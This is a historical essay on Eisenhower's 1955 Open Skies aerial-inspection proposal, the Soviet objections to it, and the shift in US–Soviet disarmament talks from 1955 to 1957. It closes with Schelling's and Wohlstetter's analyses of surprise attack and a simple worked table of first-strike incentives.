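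At the buffet, Khrushchev spoke of both intelligence services gaining and did not claim that the exchange would be unequal. But the American writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, who wanted the plan to succeed, thought inequality was the real reason for Soviet resistance and conceded that it "would not be an equal bargain". Anyone could photograph 99 per cent of American territory by hiring a private aeroplane, he wrote, and the Russians had surely done so. American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy because reconnaissance planes could not fly far past the frontier without being shot down, and camera balloons drifted with the wind. He suspected that Soviet leaders also wanted to stop Americans from getting photographs of their labour camps.

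The obvious American reply, that both countries would accept the same terms, does not answer the objection, because the right to inspect is worth more to the side that knows less about the other. A better reply is that Soviet secrecy caused much of the fear, so any plan that reduced the fear would have to reveal more about the Soviet Union. That argument is logically sound, but it suggests that Moscow deserved something in exchange. The control posts that Eisenhower was willing to accept hardly counted as compensation, since the Soviet Union would have had to host them as well.

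The charge about targets was more serious. Planners cannot send a bomber to a base they have not located, so secrecy gave Soviet forces inexpensive protection. Moscow had reason to value it because American war plans made the Soviet bomber force the first target, and an effective strike on that force required good maps. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that the president's whole defence policy was based on the premise that the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, effectively enough to prevent a massive Soviet reply.

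The American answer, which Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson gave the National Security Council on 28 July, was that the plan would reduce fear because states would know where a potential enemy's forces were. Eisenhower had told Khrushchev and Zhukov much the same at the buffet, after they objected that aerial photographs were valuable in wartime. Both sides had a point, because the same photograph can reassure a government and help it attack. Later writers call this problem the transparency-security trade-off.

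But aerial photographs stay useful for targeting much longer than for warning. A picture of bombers parked as usual is out of date within hours, while a runway stays where it is for years. Even the coarse pictures from the general survey Whitmore described would have shown the airfields, and the blueprints would have revealed many locations before the first flight. If either government had then cancelled the arrangement, both countries would have lost their warning, but the United States would have kept its target map. Wilson and Eisenhower did not address this difference.

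The charge is also hard to reconcile with Bulganin's speech of 4 August. If the Soviet Union could conceal anything, photographs would not give an attacker many targets. The claims are compatible only if photographs show large fixed sites, such as airfields and factories, but miss whatever a government has carefully hidden. That was a reasonable view of photography in the 1950s. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said in July 1956 that aircraft would not detect properly camouflaged rocket-launching platforms. On this view, the flights would have been better at finding targets than at detecting a careful attacker, although the American designers hoped that blueprints and ground observers would make concealment harder.

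Khrushchev complained, correctly, that the plan reduced no weapons, and Soviet negotiators called it "control without disarmament". Eisenhower said he had told Khrushchev that the flights would ease international tension and that the better political climate would make cuts possible later. Eisenhower's *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955) presented the offer "not as a cure-all" but as a way to create a fresh atmosphere. American officials described it as a gateway to disarmament, and the Russians asked to see in writing what would follow. According to the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, the Americans did not know, and the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office could not agree.

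Eisenhower was more specific in his letter of March 1956. Once air and ground inspection was working satisfactorily, he wrote, the United States would be prepared to negotiate a worldwide end to using newly produced fissile material in weapons. This partly answered the fear that stockpiles would keep growing. Trachtenberg points out that American officials also knew such a halt would lock in their nuclear lead. In the same letter, Eisenhower predicted that general troop cuts would be hard to agree on and said the United States would keep its nuclear stocks during the early phases.

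The Soviet Union would therefore have opened its territory at once in return for an American promise to negotiate limits later. Khrushchev had good reason to think this a poor trade. The flights could still have been useful without cuts, because a country benefits from feeling safer from surprise attack even if its rival keeps every bomber. Molotov's alternative was no better for the United States, which would have had to carry out most of its disarmament before its aircraft could help verify Soviet cuts.

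Bulganin's point about other countries identified a real gap in the plan, and it was the objection the Americans came closest to meeting. In October they offered to include countries with American bases, and in March 1956 Eisenhower wrote that he would expect the system to cover both powers' forces and facilities abroad, provided the other nations concerned agreed. Washington had to attach that condition because it could not consent for its allies, but the condition would have left part of the Soviet Union's protection dependent on governments that had promised nothing.

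Moscow made its own offer on 17 November 1956, saying it was prepared to consider aerial photography in a zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line where NATO faced the Warsaw Pact in Europe. Clemens and Griffiths observe that this zone would have covered much of NATO's defences and little Soviet territory, and that the offer set no date or stage for the flights to begin. Still, Soviet leaders were evidently willing to discuss aerial photography if most of the area photographed lay outside the Soviet Union.

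### Was it espionage?

Espionage usually means collecting a state's secrets without its permission. By that definition, the Open Skies flights would have been inspection, because both governments would have agreed to them and officers of the host country would have been aboard. The United States was already developing a plane for flights without Soviet permission, the U-2, which could cross closed areas of the Soviet Union without interception. CIA director Allen Dulles confirmed in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* that this work was in progress when the summit met.

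A photograph of a Soviet airfield would count as espionage if a U-2 pilot took it and as inspection if an Open Skies crew did, even if the two pictures were identical, because the Soviet Union would have consented only to the second flight. Whether Khrushchev should have consented is a separate question, and he could reasonably refuse to provide by agreement the same information he would not let a spy collect.

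The offer also differed from ordinary spying because it was reciprocal. Governments that spy on others do not normally agree to be spied on in return, but Eisenhower was inviting Soviet aircraft to photograph all of the United States. Both countries would have had the same right to fly, although the photographs would not have been equally valuable to them.

The Soviet case was strongest on who would hold the photographs. Each side would take its pictures home, where its analysts could pass them to the officers who planned bombing raids. Eisenhower's speech set no limit on their use, and it is hard to see how anyone could have enforced one. Both disarmament plans of March 1955 had relied on international control bodies. In principle, such a body could have reported whether it saw preparations for an attack without revealing where the airfields were. It would probably have been slower, and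 neither government was likely to stake its survival on a warning from officials it did not control. The Americans therefore had a sensible reason to keep the photographs in national hands, but this meant that the inspections would have looked much like intelligence work, except that the host country had permitted them.

The remaining test is whether the observation would have helped verify an obligation. Gromyko said it would not, and he was right if the obligation had to be a limit on weapons, because no such limit existed. But both countries had promised in the UN Charter not to attack other states, as Eisenhower reminded Bulganin in January 1956. A crew looking for signs of a coming attack would have helped check that promise. Eisenhower came close to this argument at the buffet when he said that peacetime photographs would confirm a joint intention not to fight. The argument is probably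 the best American answer to the espionage charge, though a promise not to attack is much harder to check than a limit of 1.5 million men.

Soviet proposals suggest that Moscow was prepared to admit foreign inspectors as part of an agreement to reduce forces, although it refused to admit aircraft before such an agreement. The plan it put forward in March 1956 would have given inspectors unlimited access to military units, bases and factories making conventional arms. Nobody tested whether Soviet officials would have honoured this.

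### What Eisenhower thought each side would gain

Over breakfast on 20 July, Eisenhower discussed with Eden and Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, which side would gain more from inspection. Eden therefore heard the substance of the offer some hours before the American delegation decided not to tell him about it. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955) records Eisenhower saying that he would accept a plan covering every American installation, because the Russians already knew where and what they all were. He would even agree to mutual flights over the two countries, and did not think the United States would lose anything by it. When John Foster Dulles mentioned that war games might pose difficulties, Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Russians watch those too.

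Eisenhower gave the example of the Smyth report, an account of the atomic bomb project published in 1945, which included a complete map of the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. He called the map "a perfect bomber's map". The remark supports the Soviet objection. Eisenhower understood that a plan of a military site helps whoever wants to bomb it, and he was relaxed about Soviet photography because such information about American sites was already public, but Soviet leaders had not published a map of their plutonium plants.

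Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower putting it more bluntly. The flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians", he said, because the Americans knew very little about Soviet installations. In another remark, he wanted to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage". Trachtenberg cites several meetings, dated from July 1955 to February 1960, in a single note for these remarks, so the note does not show when Eisenhower made each one.

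The dates of these remarks matter because one from 1960 might be hindsight, while one from before the speech would show that Eisenhower had already weighed the advantage. The note dates one of the meetings 20 July 1957, but the page it cites falls among documents from July 1955. This is apparently the meeting at the president's villa that the State Department lists for the evening before the speech. Even without it, the breakfast record shows that Eisenhower expected his own country to lose very little by the exchange.

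### Whether he wanted Moscow to accept

Trachtenberg concludes that American officials knew the offer was one-sided and assumed the Soviet Union would probably refuse it. He sees the administration's arms control policy as largely a charade to avoid offending world opinion. He also doubts that the flights would have done much to prevent a surprise attack. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command, said he could mount one against Russia "no matter how much overflight was going on".

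LeMay's remark counts against the military case for the plan, but it is weaker evidence of Eisenhower's motives. It comes from the record of a telephone call on 30 September, ten weeks after the speech, and does not show what the president believed in July. LeMay was also talking about his own bombers, and a smaller Soviet force might have found it harder to prepare unseen.

Walt Rostow took a kinder view in his later book on the proposal, though he was defending an idea he had helped to produce as chairman of the Quantico panel. He argued that American officials were alarmed at how little they knew about the Soviet missile programme, and were also convinced that serious arms control needed reliable mutual inspection. Charles Appleby had no such stake in the proposal, and his 1987 dissertation, *Eisenhower and Arms Control*, takes the administration's policy much more seriously than Trachtenberg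 does. Trachtenberg notes this difference himself but still calls the dissertation the best study of the subject.

The National Security Council's discussion of 28 July also counts against reading the offer as a bluff. The meeting was secret, so the participants had no foreign audience to impress, and Khrushchev had already refused. Dulles nevertheless wanted to send Moscow a note with further details of the plan. Stassen said his staff were already drafting one. Eisenhower wanted to keep pushing the proposal, even if it meant accepting some Soviet ideas on inspection.

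The same record shows that they enjoyed the political benefits. Dulles told the Council that Geneva had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. He advised holding off for at least a month on criticising the Russians for their refusal, which suggests he expected to do so eventually. In October 1956 Eisenhower reminded Bulganin that the Soviet government had rejected even this proposal, which he had "suggested as a first step".

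Trachtenberg's evidence that the proposal was one-sided does not prove that Eisenhower hoped for a refusal. If the flights would have helped the United States more than the Soviet Union, he had good reason to want Khrushchev to accept. He could have made the offer sincerely even though the Russians would probably reject it, because it was attractive to Washington whether or not they accepted.

What Eisenhower would have given up for Soviet agreement is a harder test of his seriousness. His 1955 concessions on control posts and on flights over other countries met part of the objection. He did not offer a definite cut in American weapons, though Khrushchev had told him at the buffet that reducing armaments was the right way to proceed.

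## How the negotiations moved away from eliminating weapons, 1955 to 1957

On 6 September 1955, within seven weeks of Eisenhower's speech, Stassen told the Subcommittee that the United States was placing a "reservation" on every position it had taken before the summit, including the disarmament plans it had supported that spring. He did not withdraw these positions outright, but the other delegates could no longer treat them as American policy.

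The Western leaders had not defended those positions at Geneva either. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the leaders never mentioned them and answered Bulganin's revised plan only by saying that fixed control posts were not enough to guard against surprise attack.

The change is clearest in what happened to one promise, the elimination of existing nuclear weapons, in the main plans of the next two years. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998), an official history of the American military chiefs, describes most of these plans.

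| Plan | Existing nuclear weapons | Safeguards against surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| Western, March–April 1955 | Eliminated after the cuts in armies | None apart from general inspection |
| Soviet, May 1955 | Eliminated in the second stage | Control posts |
| British and French, March 1956 | Eliminated in the third stage | Flights and control posts in the first stage |
| Soviet, March 1956 | Left to a later agreement | Control posts, and joint inspection in Central Europe |
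| American, April 1956 | Not mentioned in the only stage proposed | Flights and control posts |
| Soviet, November 1956 | Eliminated within two years | Control posts, and flights over part of Europe |
| Western, August 1957 | Partly turned over to peaceful uses | Flights and ground posts in agreed zones |

The American government left the promise out of every plan it made on its own after July 1955. The Soviet government left it out in March 1956 but had put it back by 12 July. Britain and France kept it until the summer of 1957, when they dropped it to join the American package.

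### The General Assembly sets new priorities

On 4 November 1954 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments* (1954). The resolution called for a treaty that would make major cuts in all armed forces, totally prohibit nuclear weapons and convert existing stocks to peaceful uses.

The resolution of 16 December 1955, which had the same long title as its 1954 predecessor, asked governments to keep working towards the 1954 goals. As initial steps, however, it gave equal priority to "confidence-building measures" and to "all such measures of adequately safeguarded disarmament as are now feasible". Its examples of confidence-building measures were Eisenhower's plan for blueprints and flights and Bulganin's plan for control posts. The United States and the Soviet Union had both already said that nobody could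 verify the destruction of nuclear stocks, so limiting disarmament to "feasible" measures postponed the elimination of nuclear weapons without anyone having to renounce it.

The four Western members of the Subcommittee sponsored the text, which American officials had been planning since at least October. The National Security Council (1955) minutes for 13 October record Stassen saying that the United States should seize the initiative in the Assembly before the Soviet Union did. While his staff drafted the resolution, Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission representatives raised what he called very serious questions about the passage on eliminating nuclear stocks.

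Britain had suggested that an international group of scientists look for ways to detect past production of fissile material. American scientists had not yet found any. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the British to drop the proposal because the United States could not share what it knew with such a group. He preferred that each country use its own scientists.

At the same meeting Dulles described Open Skies more coolly than he had in July. He said it was more a means of changing "the atmosphere of the world" than a technical proposal, and that it had put the Russians "on the hook". Eisenhower had in effect offered to open the whole country to inspection, and Dulles doubted that Washington should now offer a trial in a small area, since Moscow might accept that to avoid accepting anything larger. Five months later the Americans offered a small-area trial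 anyway.

The Assembly voted 56 to 7 to support two plans that had not existed a year earlier, but it was no longer unanimous, as it had been in 1954.

### What Washington would not agree to

On 26 January 1956 Stassen asked the National Security Council to approve a new disarmament policy. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records at length his colleagues' criticisms of it.

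His offer to Moscow depended on the flights. If the Soviet Union accepted them, and planes were in the air within a year, the United States would by then have cut its forces from 2.8 million to 2.5 million, provided the Soviets also made modest cuts. It might also have cut its defence budget by 5 per cent. After perhaps two years, both countries would stop making fissile material for weapons. They would also give each other notice of troop movements, and either could take countermeasures if the other cheated.

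Stassen then listed five things the United States would refuse to do. It would not eliminate its existing nuclear weapons or stop testing. It would not make drastic cuts in its forces for about five years. It would not sign any agreement that inspectors could not effectively check, or any agreement at all unless the Soviet bloc "opened up".

The fourth refusal made the first more or less permanent, because inspectors could not check an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons. The fifth made Soviet secrecy the main subject of the talks. In the spring of 1955, governments had argued about how many soldiers and bombs each country might keep, and inspection was meant to enforce those limits. Stassen now said that assurance against surprise attack was more important than agreement with the Soviet Union on any particular level of arms.

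To get that assurance he wanted 30,000 to 40,000 inspectors, a number he justified with charts of the Soviet bloc's area, borders, airfields, railway junctions and ports. Other estimates were similar. In October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had put the ground inspection force at 35,738, nearly half of them from the Air Force. Even this force would have inspected nuclear storage sites only from the outside. Stassen's own plan of November had called for 280 ground posts in the Soviet Union and between 20,000 and 30,000 people, at a cost of $600 million to $700 million a year.

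Eisenhower was surprised by these figures when he heard them at a meeting in December, and he doubted that the United States could seriously propose so many inspectors. At the same meeting, Condit reports, Stassen turned against his own scheme and said that 20,000 inspectors in the Soviet Union would be virtual hostages, but five weeks later he was asking for more inspectors.

Dulles told the Council in January that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" to inspection on such a scale, least of all when it would get no appreciable cut in American arms until the whole system was running. He conceded that nobody could find hidden bombs, but said inspectors could watch the bombers and missiles that would deliver them, and proposed that the two countries limit those instead. He thought perhaps as few as a thousand inspectors in the Soviet Union would be enough to prevent a surprise attack.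 He also thought armies were the worst place for Stassen to begin, because they were the hardest forces to count and a dictatorship could expand its army quickly and quietly.

This was a better answer to the problem of hidden stocks than anything else the Council heard that day. A government with fifty secret bombs gains much less from them if it has few aircraft able to carry them, and aircraft are easier to find. It was also real disarmament, whereas Stassen's scheme was mostly observation with small cuts. But the figure of a thousand inspectors was little more than a guess, and Dulles said he would defer to the military. The Joint Chiefs had recently told their staff to redesign the first step of their own plan around a maximum of a thousand, which suggests that nobody knew how many the job required. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, also thought that far fewer than 30,000 might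 do if they could move freely. Stassen answered that the communications network alone would need many thousands of people.

Treasury Secretary George Humphrey objected to any limit on American nuclear forces and delivery systems while Soviet armies remained unlimited. He said nuclear strength was the country's one great advantage, and without it the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe. Dulles partly agreed, insisting that the United States must stay free to use atomic weapons in a war that the Soviet Union had started without them. It is hard to see how a government with that requirement could have offered to give the weapons up, even if there had been a way to find every one.

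Admiral Radford spoke for the Joint Chiefs, who doubted the inspection system and believed Soviet leaders would break any agreement as soon as doing so benefited them. Radford also feared that the United States would be unable to withdraw from a bad agreement because its allies would insist on keeping it. He cited Korea, where he said the allies were pressing Washington to observe the armistice strictly even though the communists were violating it. Wilson thought his colleagues worried too much about inspection and too little about how they would respond to a violation. Stassen's policy did include escape clauses and countermeasures for that case, and he replied that earlier disarmament plans had provided no legal recourse against violations.

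Towards the end Dulles said that disarmament proposals were probably "an operation in public relations rather than actual disarmament proposals". He said there would be no disarmament until the Russians showed good faith, but the United States had to seem to strive for it or lose its allies. Stassen replied that the best propaganda would be an offer the government was prepared to carry out. Dulles's remark is damaging, though it seems inconsistent with the serious alternative he had proposed about an hour earlier.

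Eisenhower said that he could have written the Joint Chiefs' objections himself, but that the Chiefs were looking too far ahead. He wanted to ease tension slightly without weakening American security. He said the country was piling up arms because it did not know what else to do, and that the arms would never make it safe. He refused to approve Stassen's policy even conditionally, and asked him to draft a speech that would test opinion abroad. In Condit's judgment, Eisenhower effectively killed the plan on 7 February when he decided not to use the drafts.

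On 1 March Eisenhower agreed to a stricter rule in its place. The United States would begin gradual, reciprocal cuts only after Moscow had accepted the flights and ground inspection and the system was working to American satisfaction, and only if the political situation was reasonably stable. American delegates could mention 2.5 million men as a starting level for the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

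### London, 1956

The Subcommittee reconvened in London in March. Britain and France revised their earlier three-stage plan, adding Eisenhower's inspection flights and Bulganin's control posts to the first stage. The third stage still ended in a ban on nuclear weapons, and now on nuclear tests as well.

The American delegation had intended to offer only the trial strip and the exchange of technical missions. Condit says that it tabled a fuller proposal because it disliked the ban in the Anglo-French plan. The American proposal covered only the first stage of a disarmament programme, so it avoided saying what would happen to the bombs in the last stage. It included the force level of 2.5 million men, an end to producing fissile material for weapons, and limits on testing.

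The Soviet delegation also stopped insisting on nuclear disarmament. On 27 March it proposed cuts in conventional forces alone. Gromyko explained that linking the two kinds of disarmament had been "a serious trouble on the way to agreement". He also offered measures that governments could adopt separately: ending hydrogen bomb tests, keeping atomic weapons away from troops in Germany, and reducing military budgets by up to 15 per cent. The plan also included a zone in Central Europe with limits on foreign troops, no atomic weapons and joint inspection.

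For a few months, neither of the two governments that owned most of the world's nuclear weapons was asking the other to destroy them. They also came close to agreeing on the size of their armies. On 12 July Gromyko accepted 2.5 million men as a first step, on condition that further cuts followed. But his offer was part of a larger programme that again included the destruction of all nuclear stocks, and in November Bulganin sent Eisenhower a comprehensive plan that openly returned to elimination. The Soviets probably returned to it partly because the Americans had offered to stop production but keep their stocks. Bulganin had complained that such a halt by itself would "legalize" existing weapons, and the West had more of them.

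In his 1961 history of the negotiations, which Bloomfield and colleagues quote, Bernhard Bechhoefer calls this whole period "interim sparring". He thought the exchanges could be only debates, even among the allies, until Washington finished reviewing its policy in mid-November 1956. The internal American record supports him. Stassen had circulated another plan in June, and the Joint Chiefs had attacked it as a threat to the nuclear stockpile. The American delegates could hardly bargain before their government had a policy.

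Eisenhower settled the policy on 21 November. Once inspectors were in place, all new fissile material would go to peaceful uses. The nuclear powers would then start transferring material from their existing stocks, but slowly enough to leave the United States with "a very substantial nuclear weapons capability" in the early stages. Testing could end after that. The flights and ground posts would protect both sides against surprise attack. The United States would make minor cuts in its forces while the inspectors moved in, without waiting for proof that the system worked. Cutting forces that early was a real concession, which the Joint Chiefs had opposed for a year.

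### The inspection zones of 1957

The Subcommittee met in London for the last time from March to September 1957 and spent much of the session negotiating the boundaries of zones for aerial inspection. The Soviet Union would not open all of its territory to foreign aircraft, but in November 1956 it had offered to consider flights over a band of Europe on both sides of the line between the alliances. The two sides now discussed which other areas they might open first.

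On 30 April the Soviet delegation added an exchange of aerial inspection zones outside Europe. Aircraft would be allowed to photograph the Soviet Union east of the 108th meridian, which runs near Lake Baikal, in return for the United States west of the 90th, which runs through Memphis. The two zones were almost equal in size, at about seven million square kilometres each, but the American one was much more valuable to inspect. It contained bomber bases, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the Nevada test site, whereas most Soviet industry and most of the Soviet population lay outside the Soviet zone.

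On 31 May, Stassen gave the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, an informal memorandum describing American ideas before the allies had agreed to them. The index to the U.S. State Department's documents for these years lists separate replies from Britain, France, West Germany and NATO. Any inspection zone in Central Europe would have opened West German territory to foreign aerial photography, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government worried that special rules for the region would help make the division of Germany permanent. A halt to nuclear tests and production would have left Britain with a small stockpile and France with no bomb.

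Dulles went to London himself and presented the agreed Western position on 2 August. The Soviet Union could choose between two inspection areas. One was all of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, Eisenhower's original offer with Canada added. The other was the Arctic, plus Alaska, Kamchatka and the islands between them. If the Soviet Union accepted either, the West would also open most of Europe, from the Atlantic to the Urals, subject to the consent of the countries concerned.

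The Arctic was a sensible place to begin because few people lived there and the shortest bomber routes between the United States and the Soviet Union crossed it, so unusual activity at northern airfields might give some hours of notice. But inspecting a zone can give warning only of an attack that passes through it, and Arctic inspection would have revealed little about an army gathering in Germany. Western governments would not open Europe alone, partly because that would have exposed allied forces while missing most Soviet long-range bombers, which could fly from central Russia over the Pole.

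On 29 August the four Western governments put the zones into a package with a suspension of tests, a halt in the production of fissile material for weapons, and limits on armies. They described the parts as inseparable. Open Skies had not required any limit on weapons when it was first proposed, but two years later its sponsors would offer it only with one. Soviet spokesmen rejected the package. The Subcommittee adjourned on 6 September and never met again.

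The UN General Assembly endorsed the main points of the Western package on 14 November, by 56 votes to 9 with 15 abstentions. The resolution still carried the old title about prohibiting atomic and hydrogen weapons. The Soviet Union had already said it would no longer negotiate in a body where the Western powers outnumbered it.

### Did Open Skies redirect the talks?

The dates make a fairly good case that Open Skies moved the negotiations away from eliminating weapons. Before Eisenhower proposed it at Geneva on 21 July 1955, the Western powers were negotiating over a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. By early September the United States had disowned that plan. The General Assembly then included Eisenhower's proposal in its list of priorities. The trial strips of 1956 and the zones of 1957 were partial versions of Open Skies, and even Moscow began to include aerial photography in its offers,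 which no Soviet plan had mentioned before Geneva. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the West shifted its proposals towards inspection instead of exploring the Soviet concessions of May 1955, and so never learned how far Moscow would have gone.

The speech also changed the argument inside Washington. Eisenhower had said at Geneva that the United States would reduce its arms once an inspection system had proved itself. The Joint Chiefs, who distrusted disarmament, used this statement to oppose earlier reductions. In November 1955, when Stassen wanted to offer modest troop cuts along with the inspection flights, they objected that this was a radical change in the president's proposal. In January they submitted a statement of policy that quoted Eisenhower's words back to him, with the key phrase in capital letters, and put off any regulation of nuclear weapons until the final phase of a comprehensive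 agreement.

The American government had lost faith in eliminating nuclear weapons well before Eisenhower's speech at Geneva. In January 1955 the Defense Department concluded that no conceivable system could ensure their elimination, even with unlimited inspection, and in May Stassen advised giving up the goal. On 30 June Dulles favoured Stassen's plan, partly because it would effectively freeze American atomic superiority. Eisenhower wanted a better system of inspection before he approved anything. Even if he had not mentioned aerial photography at Geneva, his officials would probably still have ended up proposing that countries keep their nuclear weapons and accept inspectors.

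The idea of starting with disclosure also predated Eisenhower's speech. In July 1951, President Truman had approved NSC 112, a disarmament policy that began with a step-by-step exchange of information about all armed forces, from the least sensitive to the most. The Joint Chiefs' October 1955 inspection plan followed almost the same order. The Defense Department had rejected this approach in its January 1955 paper, arguing that disclosure would help an aggressor by revealing the other country's hidden and most important military assets, without any real reduction in arms. Khrushchev said much the same at Geneva six months later. Eisenhower's speech separated observation from the rest of a disarmament plan, offered it to Moscow at once, and publicly committed a doubtful Pentagon to it.

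The difficulty of checking stocks explains why elimination looked impractical, but it does not explain the timing of the shift very well. Everyone in the Subcommittee knew by May 1955 that bombs could be hidden from inspectors. Britain and France still went on proposing elimination for another year, and the Soviet Union returned to it within months of dropping it from its proposals. A government can propose something it cannot verify if it wants the credit or is willing to risk some cheating. Only the United States treated the technical problem as ruling out elimination, and it also had the most bombs to give up.

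American reliance on nuclear weapons therefore probably mattered more than the technical problem did. It explains refusals that had nothing to do with hidden stocks, such as the refusal to stop testing, and the cold reception of Dulles's plan to limit bombers, which inspectors could have counted. The main difficulty for this explanation is Eisenhower, who had said in private that he would abolish the weapons at once if anyone could show him a foolproof system. There is no good reason to think he was lying, but his advisers did not share his view, and because no such system existed, he never had to overrule them.

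Allied and public opinion kept the United States negotiating and can explain why it offered something, but not why the offer consisted mainly of inspection. In January 1955 the Defense Department believed that the arms race was safer than any agreement it was likely to get, yet it still favoured negotiating so that other countries would not be drawn into a bad one. Open Skies suited this need very well because it was easy to understand and, as Eisenhower told the Council, polls after Geneva showed more people abroad believing that the United States wanted peace. But people who feared nuclear war mostly wanted fewer weapons, and Dulles warned in January 1956 that the world would not regard Stassen's programme as an honest attempt to reduce them.

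Soviet leaders had moved towards smaller agreements on their own. Their plan of 10 May 1955 already contained the control posts and a test ban, ten weeks before Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, and in 1956 they proposed such measures separately. Bloomfield and colleagues connect this to the military balance. Moscow was weaker in bombers but expected its missile programme to change that, so it had little reason to accept a sweeping settlement that would stop it from catching up. Control posts and restrictions on weapons in Germany would have made it safer in the meantime while requiring it to give up little. They think Moscow could not have accepted Open Skies. On this account, Eisenhower's proposal had almost no influence on the Soviet half of the change, apart from the later offers to allow some photography.

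So the speech did not cause either government to give up on eliminating nuclear weapons. Washington had largely done so already, and Moscow did so only briefly. It did decide what the Western powers would talk about in public once they had stopped talking about elimination, and it probably brought the change forward, since the review that Eisenhower had ordered in June might have dragged on for another year. (The review that he did get took until November 1956.)

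The goal of eliminating weapons also returned, so the turn away from it in 1955 was not permanent. In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed "general and complete disarmament" to the General Assembly, under which all states would abolish their armed forces and weapons, including nuclear weapons, within four years. Western governments doubted that he meant it, but in 1961 the United States joined the Soviet Union in formally accepting it as the goal of negotiations.

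Meanwhile, a ban on nuclear tests came to dominate the talks, more because people feared radioactive fallout than because they feared surprise attack. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. Bulganin endorsed the idea in a letter to Eisenhower three weeks before the election and argued that a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower answered that American instruments could not detect every Soviet test and that his government would stop testing only as part of a wider agreement with safeguards.

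The link between a test suspension and other disarmament measures gradually weakened. The August 1957 package offered to suspend tests for a limited period, but only together with its other measures. Stassen then proposed a revision that would allow a two-year suspension, with eight to twelve monitoring stations in each country, without a zone against surprise attack. By the end of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing and were negotiating a treaty. The treaty they signed in 1963 limited what they could do with their weapons but did not cover underground tests, because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year.

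## When being seen makes an attack less likely, and when more

When Dulles defended Open Skies in July 1955, he was thinking of a government that would start a nuclear war if it felt certain of escaping retaliation. Three years later the American economist Thomas Schelling analysed a different danger, in which two governments both prefer peace but go to war because each fears the other is about to strike. Inspection can calm that fear, but it can also show each side where to aim. By the end of 1958 a scientist on the American side of the talks privately thought that inspection alone might leave his country worse off.

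### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up attacking each other only because of what each expected the other to expect. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force, and it became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the 1980 edition, the chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar (Schelling, 1980). Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may realise this, so each has a reason to shoot first.

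Governments in this position lack crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. Two countries can lack it even if each is able to destroy the other. Schelling compared them to gunfighters in a Western. Either man could kill the other, but it was not certain that both would die, so each had reason to draw first. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back, drawing first would gain him very little. A nuclear power can count on striking back if enough of its bombers or missiles would survive an attack. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

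This reasoning can count against disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A treaty allowing 800 missiles a side would therefore make a successful first strike harder than a treaty allowing 200. Schelling thought the model too specialised to make a strong case for arms races, and it leaves out the greater damage larger forces would do if war came anyway. But it shows that preventing surprise attack and reducing weapons can conflict.

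Schelling referred readers who thought American forces were safe to *The Delicate Balance of Terror* by Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND colleague. Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the common belief that two nuclear powers automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive. Even if the Air Force dispersed them to ten places and gave them extremely strong shelters, he put the chance of one surviving the attack at about one in a million. A surviving bomber would still have to receive its orders, reach the Soviet Union with enough fuel, get past the air defences and destroy a target that might itself have shelters.

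The real bomber force was much larger, but Wohlstetter thought it was also in danger. Its aircraft flew an average of 31 hours a month, so about 96 per cent were on the ground at any moment. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a Soviet missile costing about 16 million dollars might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he estimated that the attacker would spend only about a tenth of what the defender lost.

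He also explained why a cautious Soviet government might attack. Impending defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe or, in his words, "fear of an attack by ourselves" might lead it to decide that striking first was the smaller risk. Exposed American bombers would make that choice more tempting.

Wohlstetter expected Soviet missiles to make this danger acute in the early 1960s, but he was wrong about the date. Soviet deployments of intercontinental missiles lagged behind American ones until the late 1960s, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. His general argument still holds, because a force that cannot survive an attack is a poor deterrent whichever side is ahead in missiles.

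### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how inspection can make a first strike either more or less attractive. Suppose a government loses nothing if there is peace, S if it strikes first, because some of the enemy's weapons survive and retaliate, and W if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of being attacked at p, its expected loss from waiting is p × W. Its loss from striking first is S, whatever the enemy was planning. A government that cares only about expected loss will therefore strike when p × W is greater than S, or when p is greater than S/W. The figures below are invented, and their units don't matter because the result depends only on this ratio.

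| | Cost of striking first (S) | Cost of being struck first (W) | Threshold (S/W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Inspection gives warning | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Inspection gives warning and reveals targets | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
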